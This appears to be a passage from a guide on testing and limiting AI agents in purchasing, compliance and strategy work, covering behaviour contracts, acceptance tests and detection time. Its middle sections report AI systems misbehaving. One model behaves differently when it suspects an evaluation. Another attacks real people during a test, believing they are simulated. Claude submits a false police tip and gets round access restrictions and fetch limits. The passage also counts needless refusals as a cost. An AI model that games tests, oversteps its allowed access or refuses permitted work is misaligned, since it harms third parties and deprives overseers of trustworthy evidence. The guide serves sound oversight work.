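When the agent and a buyer disagree in the shadow run, an expert needs to judge whether either was wrong. Suppose they differ on 20 of 400 orders, and the expert finds the agent wrong in eight, the buyer wrong in nine and both choices acceptable in three. The agent's error rate is then at least 2%. It may be higher, because both could have made the same mistake on orders where they agreed, for example by using the same out-of-date price. The expert should therefore also check a random sample of those orders. A shadow run can't show how suppliers would respond to the agent, because the agent sends them nothing.

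Before the shadow run starts, the firm should decide what to record. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns that information about failures and operating conditions may be unrecoverable if nobody collected it from the beginning. For example, a count of 12 bad orders is of little use without the total number of orders the agent handled.

### Acceptance tests that let the agent stop

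An acceptance test needs a written statement of what the agent should do. Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, calls this statement a behaviour contract, although it is a specification and has no legal force. It is separate from the agent's prompt and model, so the firm can change either and test the result against the same rules. Each behaviour contract covers one consequential decision. The business owner approves it, and an engineering lead maintains the tests. For small glove orders, its five parts might look like this:

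| Part | Glove-order example |
|---|---|
| Preconditions | The software has identified the requester and found a current approved quote, the supplier list and the budget |
| Input | A request for goods costing less than $250 |
| Acceptable outcomes | A correct order, a question about an unclear request, a stop that names the missing evidence, or referral to the manager |
| Verdict | Software checks price, supplier and quantity; a grader tested against experts judges the explanation |
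| Operating limits | At most 15 tool calls, and no changes to bank details |

In three of the four acceptable outcomes, the agent does not order the gloves. Song distinguishes between them because they have different causes. An agent clarifies when the request is ambiguous, abstains when evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory, and escalates when an accountable person should decide.

The rule on missing evidence would help with the draft price from the first section. If the search for an approved quote times out, a quote may still exist, so the agent must stop and name the missing item. Song demonstrates why with a small program that divides electricity demand between two data centres. One version treated a missing record as zero capacity and reported a 200-kilowatt shortage that might not exist. The other withheld the calculation and named the site with no record.

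If every abstention counted as a success, an agent could pass by refusing all work. Song therefore puts each run into one of five classes, from worst to best: prohibited action, incorrect conclusion, avoidable abstention, appropriate abstention and correct resolution. An abstention is avoidable if the agent refused or referred the work when it had both the evidence and the authority to act. The firm limits avoidable abstentions as well as errors.

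A model's output can vary from run to run, so Song repeats each case three to five times and counts it as passed only if every repeat succeeds. Rules on safety, authority and abstention require a 100% pass rate, while ordinary cases might require 95%. In Song's invented example, a new prompt for an agent that moderates product reviews cuts needless escalations from ten to three, but also makes the agent approve three reviews that contain personal data. The 100% requirement blocks the release even though the overall score rises.

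A perfect score on the safety cases is limited evidence that an agent follows the rules. Running 20 cases five times each gives 100 trials, and an agent that breaks a rule in 2% of trials has a 13% chance of passing them all (0.98^100). By the 3/*n* bound, 100 clean trials show at best that the rate of violations is below 3%, and repeating a case gives little information about situations the tests leave out. Song therefore enforces prohibitions in software outside the model, so that a bad proposal from the agent has no effect.

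There is little evidence for the method as a whole. Song's only executed example is the electricity program, which contains no language model, and no controlled study has compared agents built this way with others. But a firm can try the method with little effort, because Song's smallest useful version is one behaviour contract with about 8 to 20 test situations.

### What a first stage is for

GovTech, the Singapore agency that builds digital government services, introduced coding agents in phases. In the first phase, according to Rajah & Tann, only GovTech employees could use them, only on low-risk systems, and without external tools. These restrictions limited the damage an agent could do.

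The agency also used this time to build what a wider release would need, including central logging, monitoring and a safe way to connect approved external tools. It tested the system against potential attacks, fixed early technical problems and made approving the agents' actions less mentally demanding. A purchasing department could similarly start with office supplies from three familiar suppliers. It might find in the first week that the approval screen hides the delivery date, a flaw that would do less harm on an order for pens than on a $30,000 contract.

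Rajah & Tann give no error rates and do not say how long the phase lasted, so the case illustrates the purpose of a first stage but not how well it worked. Success in a first phase is also weak evidence that later ones will succeed, because GovTech's staff are probably better at spotting a bad command than employees of other agencies, and low-risk systems give an agent fewer ways to cause serious harm. A firm needs new evidence each time it adds a new group of users or a new kind of system.

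### Why tests can overstate safety in use

Test cases stay the same while a firm's suppliers, prices and forms change. Song argues that most changes in an agent's behaviour start outside the team that runs it, for example when a policy owner revises a rule or another department changes a database. If the finance department starts leaving the budget field blank for projects under review, an agent that passed every test may read the blank as no limit. The firm should therefore check both the agent's results and any changes to its data sources, and add a test case for each failure it finds in live work.

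Suppliers also replace models. Song treats a replacement as a new release, even when the supplier forces it and no code has changed. The firm records which model, prompt, tools and rules it released together, so that it can return to that combination if the supplier still offers the old model.

A firm can compare the old and new models by running both on the same saved cases. Suppose that on 300 orders the new model corrects 12 of the old one's errors and makes four new ones. McNemar's test, which Song recommends, uses only the 16 orders where the two differ and gives (|12 − 4| − 1)²/(12 + 4) = 3.1. This is below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level, so the improvement could be due to chance. Someone should also look at the four new errors, because one payment to the wrong account could outweigh all 12 corrections.

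A model may also recognise that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, examined a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which is a test for misbehaviour (UK AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). A model that suspects a test may still behave as it would in real use, but if it behaves better, good results will overstate how safe it is.

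Anthropic's own audit examined the model's internal activity for signs that a belief in being tested had shaped a concrete choice. It found them in 43% of transcripts, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports these figures and objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how far the belief changed behaviour, or in which direction. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that awareness of being tested may be more common than the company believes.

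Believing that a situation is simulated can also make an agent behave worse. During a security test at AISI in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulations and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model reasoned that nothing was real. A firm should do the same if its agent sends a false invoice in a test and explains that the customer looked fictitious.

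All these tests looked for serious misconduct. A model may be less likely to recognise an ordinary set of invoices as a test, or to behave differently if it does. A firm can check for a difference by comparing the agent's error rate in tests with the rate an expert finds in a random sample of live work. If the rates are 0.5% in tests and 2% in live work, the firm should base its limits on the 2%, whatever the cause of the gap. The shadow run helps because it uses real requests, although an agent might detect that it has no tool for sending orders. Song also recommends confirming a simulated improvement on a small share of live work before releasing it fully.

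Automated monitors may not make up for weak tests. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

### Detection time as part of a limit

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, saying it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had asked the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Anthropic discovered the false tip more than two months later, according to a TechCrunch report cited in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026). Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent the tip (CBS News, 2026). The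 police then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of incident. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

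Most of the incidents are what Anthropic calls persistence, in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. An acceptance test that gives credit only for finished tasks would reward this behaviour, which is a good reason to count a justified stop as a success. Anthropic also thinks clearer statements of the target, permitted actions and network boundary might have prevented some of the failures, according to a Korean summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026).

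The police tip did little harm partly because it was a single form. When an agent keeps repeating a mistake, the damage depends on how soon somebody notices. The firm in the section on thresholds had to find a repeated error within 25 orders to keep its loss to $50,000. If the firm finds such errors within one working day, the agent can send 25 orders a day, but if it takes five days, the agent can send only five a day. If it took about 58 working days, as in Philadelphia, the agent could send fewer than one order every two days.

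A complete limit therefore includes the largest value allowed, the number of actions allowed in a period and the longest acceptable detection time. The firm can measure detection time without sending anything to a supplier, by planting a repeated error in the completed orders that reviewers sample and timing how long it takes someone to report it. It should not rely on outsiders to complain, because they may not know an AI is involved. The police, for example, did not know that the tip came from an AI model.

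A search can also miss an incident by leaving out relevant records. In July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic announced three cases in which Claude had gained access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search left out transcripts of some runs that also turned out to have internet access. The company identified those transcripts in August, and they contained a fourth case, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. A firm with agents in purchasing, compliance and IT could easily leave one department's logs out of a search.

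### Lowering and raising a limit

Before releasing an agent, a firm should agree on what will trigger a lower limit, because a manager who depends on the agent will find reasons to delay the change after something goes wrong. The numbers below are examples for the purchasing agent.

| Trigger | Immediate change | What restores the limit |
|---|---|---|
| An error costs over $5,000, or money goes to the wrong account | That kind of action needs approval again | The firm fixes the cause, adds a test for it and gathers new evidence |
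| Reviewers refuse ten or more of 200 orders in a week | The orders affected need approval | Planted errors and an expert check show what changed |
| The supplier changes the model | All actions need approval | The new model passes the old tests and a trial on live work |
| An order has no decision record | The agent stops sending orders | The firm reconstructs the record and repairs the logging |
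| Somebody finds an error later than the agreed time | The agent may send fewer orders a day | A planted error shows that detection is fast enough again |

A trigger based on the number of refusals has to allow for chance. If reviewers normally refuse 2% of 200 orders a week, four refusals are typical. Eight or more would occur by chance in about one week in 20, so a trigger at eight would cause two or three false alarms a year. A trigger at ten would cause about one every two years. A rise in refusals can mean that the agent has got worse or that reviewers have become more careful, and the planted errors help to distinguish the two.

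Anyone on duty should be able to lower a limit quickly, and software can lower it automatically when a record is missing. In Song's example, a serious breach switches off automatic publishing, and reviews wait for a person. Raising a limit should take longer and need the same signatures as the original release. Song also bars software that improves the agent from changing the criteria the firm uses to score the agent.

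After its July incident, AISI paused its riskiest security tests and committed to tightening controls on internet access, monitoring tests live and reassessing how it designs them. After making those changes, it resumed most of its testing around the start of October, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Anthropic has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. According to the Korean summary, access will stay off until the company has confirmed its security and monitoring measures.

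A firm can raise a limit when it has checked more cases, even if the agent has not improved. Suppose an expert keeps finding errors in 2% of orders. As the expert checks more orders, the upper bound on the error rate falls, so the limit rises under the earlier assumptions (a $35 review that catches 70% of errors, and a loss of 10% of the order's value).

| Orders checked | Errors found | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Largest order without approval |
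|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 6.2% | $8,000 |
| 500 | 10 | 3.4% | $15,000 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 2.9% | $17,000 |
| 3,000 | 60 | 2.5% | $20,000 |

The limit approaches $25,000, the limit that would apply if the error rate were known to be 2%, but most of the increase comes in the first few hundred orders. The signing limit of the person the agent works for still applies.

The firm has to fix the number of cases in advance. An agent with a 1% error rate has only a 5% chance of getting a given set of 300 orders right, but if the firm restarts the count after each error, the agent will eventually get 300 in a row right. A streak reached this way does not show that the error rate is low, so it is not a sound reason to widen the agent's limits.

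### A calendar for each kind of decision

Evidence accumulates at different speeds for the three kinds of decision, so reviewing all the firm's agents quarterly would be too late for purchasing and too early for strategy.

| | Contract actions | Compliance responses | Long-horizon strategic support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular check | Weekly | At the end of each sampling cycle, such as a month | On the date each forecast falls due |
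| Main evidence | Sampled orders, refusals, invoices and losses | Sampled closures, and old cases rerun | Forecast scores compared with a baseline |
| Earliest case for a wider limit | One or two months, for 300 orders | Six months, for 1,200 closures at 200 a month | Most of a year, for about 64 forecasts |
| What a wider limit allows | Larger orders without approval | Closing one more type of alert alone | More weight for the agent's probabilities |

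The six months for compliance are enough only if expert reviewers find no wrongly closed alerts, and a supplier may replace the model before they end. The bank can ask for advance notice of a replacement in its contract and run the new model on alerts that experts have already reviewed, which recovers some of the evidence without waiting for new alerts. The bank should lower the limit as soon as there is reason to, even in the middle of a cycle. If a reviewer finds that the agent closed an obvious case of structuring, for example, the bank should send alerts of that type back to an analyst the same day.

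The firm should schedule reviews of strategic advice around the dates in the agent's forecasts. If the agent gave a 90% chance that the regulator would grant an import licence by 30 June and the regulator refuses, the firm should review on 1 July other advice that relied on that forecast, even if the next board meeting is in September. One wrong forecast is weak evidence about the agent, but the refusal may remove the reason for entering the market. The plant closure stays in tier 3 however well the agent's forecasts score, because accurate forecasts do not make the recommendation itself easier to check.

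### The cost of limits that are too tight

Suppose an error on a small order would cost $500, 2% of orders contain errors, and reviewers catch 70% of those errors. A review then saves $7 on average and costs $35, so reviewing 1,000 such orders wastes $28,000. Review also delays the orders, and reviewers who have approved hundreds of them may check the one that matters less carefully. Staff who find the agent too slow may start using an AI tool that the firm doesn't know about and can't monitor.

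Song's avoidable abstentions measure part of this loss. If the agent refers 100 orders to a manager in a month, and an expert finds that it had the evidence and authority to send 60 of them itself, the firm can look for the rule that caused those 60 referrals. The agent may be stopping whenever a supplier abbreviates its name, which the firm can fix without giving the agent any new authority.

A complete ban also produces no evidence about whether the agent could do the work. If an agent has no tool for renewing subscriptions, the firm cannot learn its error rate on renewals. The firm can gather this evidence with little extra effort by keeping the agent in a shadow run for barred actions, in which it records what it would have done while a person makes the decision.

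Managers will hear far more complaints about tight limits than about loose ones, because the drawbacks of a tight limit are visible every day, whereas a loose limit may look harmless until there is a serious mistake. In purchasing, the firm can settle the argument with the break-even formula, because the costs of tight and loose limits are both in money and the results arrive within weeks. In compliance, complaints from analysts should not be enough to raise a limit, because the victims of a wrongly closed alert are in no position to complain. With strategic advice, a tight limit is a small burden, since a board that takes months to choose a plant can spare an afternoon to write down its own view first.
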